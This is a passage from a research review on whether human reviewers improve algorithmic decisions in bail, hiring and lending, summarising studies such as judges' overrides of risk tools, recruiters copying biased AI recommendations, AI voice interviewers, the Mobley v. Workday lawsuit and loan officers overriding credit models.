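Reviewers' incentives also affect whether they follow an algorithm's advice. In the United States, bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Albright,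 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because she can point to it if the defendant reoffends. An organisation that measured d and f in a quiet trial could therefore find different rates in daily use.

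### People and AI together

The broadest evidence on whether people improve on AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored differently, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

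On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (effect size −0.23).

The results depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Decisions among fixed options showed losses, while tasks such as writing or drawing showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

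In one of the included studies, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, although the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's 73% accuracy were the same. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they made more of the AI's answers wrong than they corrected. When the task was to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Errors fell from the AI's 27 in 100 to 10, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes, a catch rate of at least 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

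This finding counts against human review as organisations tend to use it. A bank usually adopts a scoring system because it predicts better than its loan officers, and adding a person did harm in that situation. However, the finding is an average over very different experiments, and many of the participants were students or people recruited online. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, analysed alone, showed no overall loss or gain.

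Newer evidence again points to a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

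Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI did alone. The other 397 can show whether people do better with AI, but not whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI alone, which a company needs to know before it pays for reviewers. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis used a division set in advance. In almost all the others, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as in most human review.

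### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

Experimenters know the right answer to every question they set, but a bank has to lend an applicant money to find out whether she will repay it. It therefore sees its wrong approvals but not its wrong refusals. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that named this difficulty, uses the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him.

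It is hard to tell whether a reviewer's overrides are any good when they prevent the outcome that would show who was right. Suppose a loan officer refuses 100 applicants whom the software would have approved. None of them gets a loan, so nobody can count how many would have defaulted. An analyst might assume that they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same scores. That assumption would make a good officer look bad if the officer had refused them because their payslips looked forged, which the score did not reflect.

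Comparisons between judges and algorithms in bail cases can depend heavily on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which no one can observe. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to estimate the share of judges who did worse than an algorithm. Under the extreme assumptions that all or none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

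Researchers have two main ways to narrow the range. One relies on courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then gets similar defendants, so the people a lenient judge releases help show what would have happened to those a strict judge jailed if they had been released. Researchers can also extend the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. This estimate is reliable only if the trend continues beyond the judges they observe.

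The other way is to decide at random which cases come with the algorithm's advice. For example, judges might see the advice for one group of 1,000 defendants and not for another. Because the groups were chosen at random, about the same number in each would behave well if released. Nobody knows that number, but suppose it is 700. If judges with the advice release 600 of these people and judges without it release 580, the first group has 100 unnecessary detentions and the second has 120. The advice has prevented 20, and this difference would be the same if the unknown number were 650 or 800. So the researchers can measure what the advice changed without knowing how many mistakes the judges made in total.

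Even complete outcome data may not show whether an override was a mistake if the decision-maker has aims the algorithm ignores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. A judge who sentences an offender may care about deserved punishment as well as reoffending, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may instead reflect what the judge thought the offender deserved. Bail decisions suit this research because judges in the places studied are legally required to consider little except the risk that a defendant will misbehave before trial. Recruiters and admissions officers have broader aims, which makes their overrides harder to evaluate.

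### Judges against algorithms

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants would misbehave if released, then simulated using it to make the bail decisions instead of judges. The model could have cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk defendants charged with something minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious.

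*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) estimates that at least 20% of the New York City judges it studied made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of case where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Whether the algorithm should decide every case was less clear, because that depended on the relative weight given to avoiding jail and avoiding misconduct. The judges were not reviewing the algorithm's advice, so the study compares judges with an algorithm, each working alone.

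Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested overrides directly in a study of 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation, and they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. A judge might do this simply because she is more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's cut-off, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the number released was the same, any difference in misconduct came from which defendants she chose.

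On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience. The difference seems to lie in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to warning signs such as a threat to a victim. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

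But the court gave its judges little chance to find such facts. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The college advisers at Georgia State, by contrast, got much of their extra information from talking to students. Judges who questioned defendants more thoroughly might have done better, though they would also have picked up more misleading impressions.

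*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about the algorithm, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, recommended either cash bail or release without it, and chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. Seeing it did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the decisions to judges, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges.

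The two courts had almost the same pattern of overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. In Dane County, judges who saw the tool's advice overrode 48% of its recommendations for cash bail and 11% of its recommendations for release without cash bail, based on the counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Yet most overrides in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done harm, while the Dane County judges did better than the tool. An organisation therefore cannot tell from its override rate whether its reviewers are helping.

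Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers evaluated the tools. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the tool's recommendations as issued, so a cut-off that was too strict counted against it. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge, so only its ranking of defendants mattered. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often. If that happened in Dane County, the county could fix much of the problem by moving the cut-off, without having judges correct individual recommendations. The studies also covered different tools and courts, and their results may not hold elsewhere.

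A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm could have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues estimated that roughly one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. But with an average of about 600 cases per judge, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

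## What has happened when recruiters work with AI?

Software is now used at every stage of hiring. Before anyone applies, it searches databases of CVs for likely candidates. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the research, says AI can also draft messages to candidates, write interview questions and summarise transcripts. Once applications arrive, screening software scores or ranks them. Many employers then ask applicants to record answers to interview questions online with no interviewer present, and AI systems now widely assess those answers, according to *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). AI voice agents can also conduct live interviews.

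In each of the workplaces described below, a person still chose whom to contact or hire. How often a person makes the rejections is less clear. In a 2024 survey by the careers website Resume Builder, 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. But that figure depends on how employers describe their own practice. The ICO's hiring manager, who glanced at the red-rated candidates before rejecting them, would probably have said she reviewed everyone.

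### Managers who overrode a job test

Some of the best evidence on overrides in hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that began giving a simple test to applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs that people often leave within months.

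A manager made an exception if she hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made exceptions more often than others with similar applicants hired people who left the job sooner.

If managers made good exceptions by noticing things the test missed, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed at least as long as the green applicants they passed over. But the firms later hired some of those green applicants, who stayed longer than the exceptions. The researchers also found no sign that the exceptions produced more, as they might have if managers had been choosing for productivity rather than for how long people would stay.

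The result fits the long record of formulas predicting better than experts. It may not extend to senior jobs, where a short test leaves out more of what matters in the job.

### People who copied a biased recommendation

A recruiter could also be worth keeping if she stops a biased system from discriminating. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, with 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which the CVs signalled through names and club memberships. All were men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so a careful participant had to give two places to one group and one to the other.

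Without AI advice, participants choosing for well-paid jobs gave white candidates the extra place about half the time. When a simulated AI system recommended only the white candidates, participants gave them the extra place 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, those candidates got the extra place 91% of the time. Recommendations favouring white candidates lowered a non-white candidate's chance of an interview from about 75% to 55% and raised a white candidate's to 95%.

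The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on how three real language models ranked similar CVs. Participants reproduced it almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the system favoured white candidates 74% of the time on average, and participants favoured them 75%.

Participants never had to choose a worse candidate to follow the system. Like the analysts who adopted the methods that Anthropic's agent argued for, they could defend each choice, and the unfairness became clear only in the totals. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would accept an unqualified white candidate over a qualified Black one. It does suggest that a reviewer who sees one vacancy at a time would struggle to detect this kind of discrimination.

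Distrust of the system protected participants from some biases more than others. When the system was severely biased in line with common American stereotypes, participants who said its recommendations were not important to their decisions changed their choices by only 4% on average. When it was just as biased in the opposite direction, their choices changed by 49%. People may be better at recognising biases they have heard about. Hiring experience made no measurable difference.

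Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. They seemed to make about 13% more choices that went against stereotypes, but the evidence is weak because none of the differences between specific groups was statistically significant. Employers already use such tests in training.

The participants were not professional recruiters, and their choices did not affect real applicants. They chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, so many of them were probably not reading closely. The researchers excluded those trials. Professionals might do better, although a recruiter with hundreds of CVs to read may not have a minute for each.

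The researchers' own account of the work, Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem. One of them, Aylin Caliskan, also does not want to put all the responsibility on the people who use these systems, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Yet Wilson and colleagues oppose removing people from hiring. They call people essential because of their "flexibility, accountability, and moral capacity", though the experiment tested none of these qualities.

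### Recruiters who corrected a skewed list

Professional recruiters in Denmark did reduce a bias in their software. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggests 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and a recruiter usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Recruiters can look through the suggestions and then search the database themselves, or skip the suggestions and only search. The system hides candidates' names, photographs and gender.

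Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being selected, and a ratio of 0.8 means that a woman's chance was 80% of a man's.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
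| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions and also searched | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates they took from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates they found by searching | 0.88 |

The software may have learned its preference for men from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs. If so, recruiters who could no longer see those details removed part of a bias that people had introduced.

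It is less certain that people and software together did better than people alone. Recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The paper's text also gives the improvement as 0.063, but its averages differ by only 0.041. The ratio counts everyone with a CV online, whether or not they could do the job, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated every woman fairly.

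A comparison within the same vacancies avoids most of these problems. Where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the software's top choices had a ratio of 0.71, and the recruiters' picks from those suggestions had a ratio of 0.79. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have wanted a varied list, consciously or not. Recruiters may also have judged some women's CVs a better match than the software did. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, but candidates on more balanced lists were no less likely to respond positively.

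Time may explain part of the difference from the American experiment. The ratio was lower among candidates whom Jobindex recruiters only saw in a list than among those they contacted, usually after examining them more closely. Jobindex recruiters could also look beyond the software's suggestions, while Wilson's participants had four minutes to consider five CVs and could not search for anyone else.

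Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI system but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better system. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". They also describe a 2019 study by Andi Peng and colleagues in which software produced gender-balanced shortlists. This reduced gender bias in some occupations, but the bias persisted in others, where the people choosing from the lists had strong preferences of their own.

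### AI interviewers and human decisions

An employer can also automate the interview and leave the decision to a recruiter. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment on this with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Eligible applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's scores on a standard test and decided whether to make an offer.

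The agent did slightly better than the firm's recruiters, who had expected it to do worse. Of every 1,000 applicants in each group, about 97 received an offer after an AI interview and 87 after a human one. Applicants assigned to the agent were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among those who accepted an offer, people the agent had interviewed were 6% more likely to be there a month later. This suggests that the agent hadn't only made weak applicants look good, since more of the people hired should then have failed or left early. In the newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after an AI interview were no less productive.

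The agent seems to have done better because it was more consistent. It followed the same guide as the recruiters but covered more of the topics on average, and it still adapted its follow-up questions to each applicant. This weakens one form of the flexibility argument, because software can now hold some of the conversations that people such as the Georgia State advisers use to learn facts an algorithm lacks. But a first interview for a call-centre job is predictable, and an applicant with an unusual history might still need a person who knows what to ask.

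Recruiters gave higher scores to people the AI agent had interviewed, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when making offers. They also took about twice as long to review the agent's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Automation therefore moved some of their work to a later stage.

After an AI interview, 3.3% of applicants reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after a human one. Overall satisfaction was almost the same. The agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the firm.

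The experiment shows that recruiters could hand over the interview without getting worse results. It does not show whether recruiters chose better than software would have, because a recruiter made the decision in every group.

It also shows a problem with letting applicants opt out of AI. Of those who had a choice, 78% chose the agent, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a recruiter. A follow-up study, described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, found that offering the choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants but hurts less experienced ones. Employers may be able to infer something about an applicant from her choice of interviewer.

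### When the software declines to decide

Some systems could decide the clear cases and send the rest to a recruiter. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, November 2026) proposes a way for interview software to detect when it has too little evidence. Suppose an applicant for a support job describes how she calmed an angry customer but never mentions checking whether the fix worked. A simple scoring system might mark her down, but Alsayed's method distinguishes an answer that omits something from one that describes bad practice.

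The software checks each answer against three criteria and must support its findings with the applicant's own words. It recommends advancing the applicant if it finds good evidence on all three criteria, and rejecting her if it finds evidence of bad practice on any of them. Otherwise it defers, making no recommendation. A further check compares three wordings of the same answer. If the software does not reach the same clear recommendation on all three, it defers on all of them.

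In the final test, on 216 invented answers, the full method made a recommendation in 85% of cases, and 3.8% of those recommendations disagreed with reference judgments. A version that looked for evidence but lacked the quotation and wording checks made recommendations in 93% of cases, with 4.5% disagreement. Plain scoring made recommendations in 71% of cases and had the lowest disagreement rate, at 1.9%. The extra caution therefore had no clear benefit.

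The wording check also held back mostly sound recommendations. Of the 11 additional recommendations it deferred, ten had matched the reference judgments. It did better in an earlier round, when 15 of the 26 it deferred had matched. These results do not make clear whether selective review would send recruiters enough of the software's mistakes. The tests also differed from real hiring, because AI wrote the answers and made nearly all the reference judgments, and no recruiter handled a deferred case.

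Alsayed warns that deferral is not the same as effective human oversight. Someone must be responsible for reassessing the applicant and able to obtain the missing evidence, and the applicant must be able to challenge the result. Otherwise, deferral only moves the uncertainty to another part of the process. If the software deferred at the same rate for an employer with 10,000 applicants, a recruiter would have about 1,480 to review, which would take nearly 250 hours at ten minutes each. If she filled the vacancies from the recommended candidates first, the deferred applicants would all be rejected without anyone having decided to reject them.

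### *Mobley v. Workday*

US courts are now considering who is responsible for rejections like these. Derek Mobley says that from 2018 he applied without success for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. He sued Workday in February 2023, after a federal agency dismissed his complaint, according to Mealey's' *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him and others because of race, age and disability.

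Workday was not the employer, so Mobley had to explain why employment law applied to it. In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of his case to proceed (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024). The law also covers employers' agents. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that an employer cannot escape liability by handing its hiring to another company, and that the other company can be liable too. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Her reasoning relied heavily on how much the software did automatically and how much authority it had, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

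In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently from one employer to another. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports Lin's answer that using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people was a single policy. She also accepted that a ranking could amount to a hiring recommendation. The group could be very large. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period.

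In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. She dismissed some other claims but let the plaintiffs correct them. In the latest ruling, on 22 June, she allowed claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim to go ahead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The California claims can include applicants from other states because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from California, according to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026).

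None of these rulings finds that Workday discriminated. They decide which allegations can go forward, and the court has not yet settled whether a human decision by the employer protects the vendor. The court's 2024 reasoning suggests the answer will depend on what recruiters did. If an employer's recruiters read every application and often departed from the ranking, Workday could argue that the employer had delegated little. That defence would be much weaker if recruiters never opened the low-ranked applications. The employer can be liable in either case.

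### What a recruiter adds

Applicants seem to value a human reviewer. Two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026), cited in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, found that people thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed an AI system's decision to reject them. An employer could therefore gain goodwill from a review even if it doesn't change the decision.

There is less evidence that recruiters improve the decisions. The clearest benefit is at Jobindex, where recruiters made the software's selection of candidates more balanced, but that benefit concerns who heard about a job, not who got one. The managers who overrode a useful test made hiring worse, and people in Wilson's experiment reproduced nearly all of the system's racial bias. An employer that relies on recruiters to prevent discrimination would need to let them search beyond the software's list, and would also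 need to compare results across many vacancies.

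## What has happened when lenders automate credit decisions?

Solely automated decisions are better established in lending than in hiring, education or healthcare. A lender handles many similar applications and eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, though not whether the people it refused would have. It can also calculate what a mistake costs, while an employer who hires the wrong person has no comparable figure. The profit on a loan is the present value of the borrower's payments, plus whatever the lender recovers after a default, minus the sum it lent.

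Lenders nevertheless differ widely in how much they automate, which Khoei calls a puzzle given the apparent benefits. At one company in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, an AI system decided every application alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, give two reasons for bringing people back. A new cap on interest rates limited how much more the company could charge risky borrowers, and competition pushed it to lend to a broader set of small businesses, whose formal records were probably less informative.

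In such cases, an officer can add soft information, the economists' term for facts and impressions that are hard to reduce to a number, such as why a shop's income fell last spring. Whether officers have such information and use it well varies by type of loan.

### Car loans

The largest direct comparison comes from a US car lender that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. In 2013 it launched an automated system alongside its underwriters, the employees who assess applications and set loan terms. About two million applications were randomly assigned to either an underwriter or the system, and 140,000 became loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

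The machine used a simple regression equation based on facts such as the borrower's credit score and income. The underwriters used written guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The two assessments were made independently, so the experiment compares people with a formula but does not test what happens when people can override it.

Incentives were part of the underwriters' problem. Lenders competed for these loans, and this lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win business could offer risky borrowers an attractive price just below that threshold. Jansen and colleagues found that, among loans in that range, those underwritten by the machine had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those underwritten by people.

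Underwriters did worse than the machine on difficult files, including thin ones, which contain little credit history, although people might have been expected to do better there. On simple, low-risk loans the two performed about equally well, but *Rise of the Machines* reports that the underwriters' results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Any private information the underwriters had about these borrowers did not make up for their difficulty in weighing many facts at once.

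The machine was not necessarily better for borrowers. It charged them 0.44 percentage points more interest on average, so some of the lender's extra profit came from them. A formula estimated from past loans may also fail when conditions change suddenly. In US car lending, human underwriters appear to have started outperforming automated systems after the pandemic began, although that evidence compares loans on either side of a credit-score threshold rather than loans assigned at random.

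### Suppliers who know their customers

Suppliers often let business customers pay later, which makes them lenders. They may learn about a customer by visiting its premises, taking its weekly orders and hearing its plans. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested whether this knowledge improves on an AI model. They worked with Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a firm will pay on time and recommends how much credit to allow it.

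At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended credit limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The others saw only the recommendation. The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Costello and colleagues report that the share of these suppliers' lending that became overdue then dropped by 13% more than the other group's.

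Almost all of that gain came from customers that were private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms with a social media presence, because the model apparently already had enough information about them.

Giving suppliers discretion made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers may have accepted this deliberately, because orders grew much faster for those with the slider than for those without it. A supplier can rationally accept some late payment to win a sale, but the model predicted only payment.

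The experiment has weaknesses. It followed payments for only two months, and its main measure of default was a bill up to 30 days late. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less and did not test a machine acting alone. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Officers who reversed refusals

Officers at the Zhejiang company have a better chance to learn something new than most reviewers do. The company's AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then talks online with the applicant and the employee who took the application, usually for about 30 minutes, and must record the reasons for the decision.

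Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. According to the company, officers rarely refused anyone the AI had recommended approving, so they mostly reconsidered applicants it had recommended refusing.

In their notes, the officers recorded what they had learned, such as the reason for a lawsuit or an odd movement of cash, the prospects of the business, or a referral from an existing client. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The officers seem to have used such facts well in their overrides. Their contribution to profit was higher by about 0.46% of the sum borrowed where the notes mentioned family support, and by about 0.44% where the notes gave an explanation for a lawsuit or cash-flow problem.

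Other factors had larger, harmful effects. When officer and borrower came from the same hometown, the officer's contribution fell by about 1% of the sum borrowed. It fell by about 1.5% when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, a complicated situation that the AI was probably better at assessing. Officers also did worse when they asked for documents that the AI had already processed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". Officers also contributed less during busy hours and around public holidays.

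The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans, and the average gain depends on generous assumptions. Nobody can observe what the AI's terms would have earned, so Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under those terms as under the officer's, and that the company would have lent the money for refused loans to other people at the going rate. Officers usually approved larger loans than the AI recommended, and loan size explains most of the difference in profit. Under the first assumption, a larger loan will nearly always look like a better decision.

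The findings about good and bad overrides are more convincing, because they held under several alternative assumptions. They do not show that borrowers benefited, since a loan can be profitable for the company and still ruin the borrower. The company rarely loses the money it lent, partly because China does not allow personal bankruptcy and partly because the company's collectors may shame a debtor in front of relatives and business contacts.

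Incentives changed how officers used their knowledge. Until July 2024, the company put no explicit weight on loan quality when it evaluated them. It then began to weigh the default rate equally with the number of loans approved. After the change, facts about family support and business prospects became more valuable, and hometown ties did less damage. But officers also did more harm when they departed from the AI on borrowers who had other loans, perhaps because officers who worried about defaults trusted their own judgment more.

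### Catching a contradictory explanation

A reviewer can sometimes improve a decision without knowing anything private about the borrower. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone.

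Evaluators' overrides were useful when the algorithm contradicted itself, as it would if it recommended refusal while highlighting facts that mostly favoured the applicant. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not make them disagree with it much more often, but helped them disagree in the right cases. They approved more of the good applicants it recommended refusing, without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse, as expected if overrides help only when the algorithm contradicts itself.

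*1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, reports another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Evaluators who had only one of the two added nothing to the result.

Loan officers who receive a long file may do best to use it to decide what to ask. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* reports that a machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at processing recorded financial data. The officers could handle only a few of the useful signals and concentrated on striking ones, such as large jumps in cash flow. But they used those signals to decide where to look for soft information, a task at which they had the advantage.

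### When lenders had no risk to judge

Private information about borrowers is valuable to lenders because it helps predict repayment. Lenders didn't need it for that purpose in the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported US small businesses during the pandemic, because the federal government guaranteed the loans. Private lenders bore no credit risk but still chose which firms to serve.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Black-owned firms were least likely to borrow from small and mid-sized banks. Personal judgment had the most room to influence decisions at those banks, according to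 NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021).

Bias was only part of the cause. Automation also made small loans worthwhile and let banks reach customers farther away. But differences in how firms applied, their existing bank relationships, their performance and their fraud rates could not fully explain the pattern. This is strong evidence against assuming that a person in the process protects minority applicants. It is weaker evidence about AI scoring, because the banks had automated the handling of applications for guaranteed loans, not the prediction of default. A model trained on a bank's past decisions could reproduce the bias that automation removed here.

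### A reason is not a review

US law gives refused applicants a right to reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell a consumer its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender does not meet the requirement to give specific reasons by saying only that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

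Suppose the applicant with 125 points needed 140. Her scores for job and home were within two points of the averages for applicants who only just passed, but she got 60 for income and they averaged 75, so the bank can give income as its main reason for refusing her. The regulation's official commentary accepts this method and lets the bank name the factor without explaining how it counted against her. If her score had fallen in a range where a loan officer decides, and the officer had refused her, the bank would have to draw its reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment.

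Suppose she has two employers but the software recorded only one salary. The bank can still truthfully send her a notice giving "income" as the reason for the refusal, without anyone opening her file. A reviewer might have noticed the second payslip. With only the notice, she has to work out that something is wrong, find the evidence and persuade the bank to look again.

If the mistake is in a credit report, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute the entry with the credit bureau. The bank does not have to reopen her application after the report is corrected, though she can apply again. Neither act gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. However, Colorado has passed a law providing for human review of some automated decisions, and the EU's highest court ruled in SCHUFA that some credit scores fall under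 the EU's rules on automated decisions.

### Which loans benefit from a person

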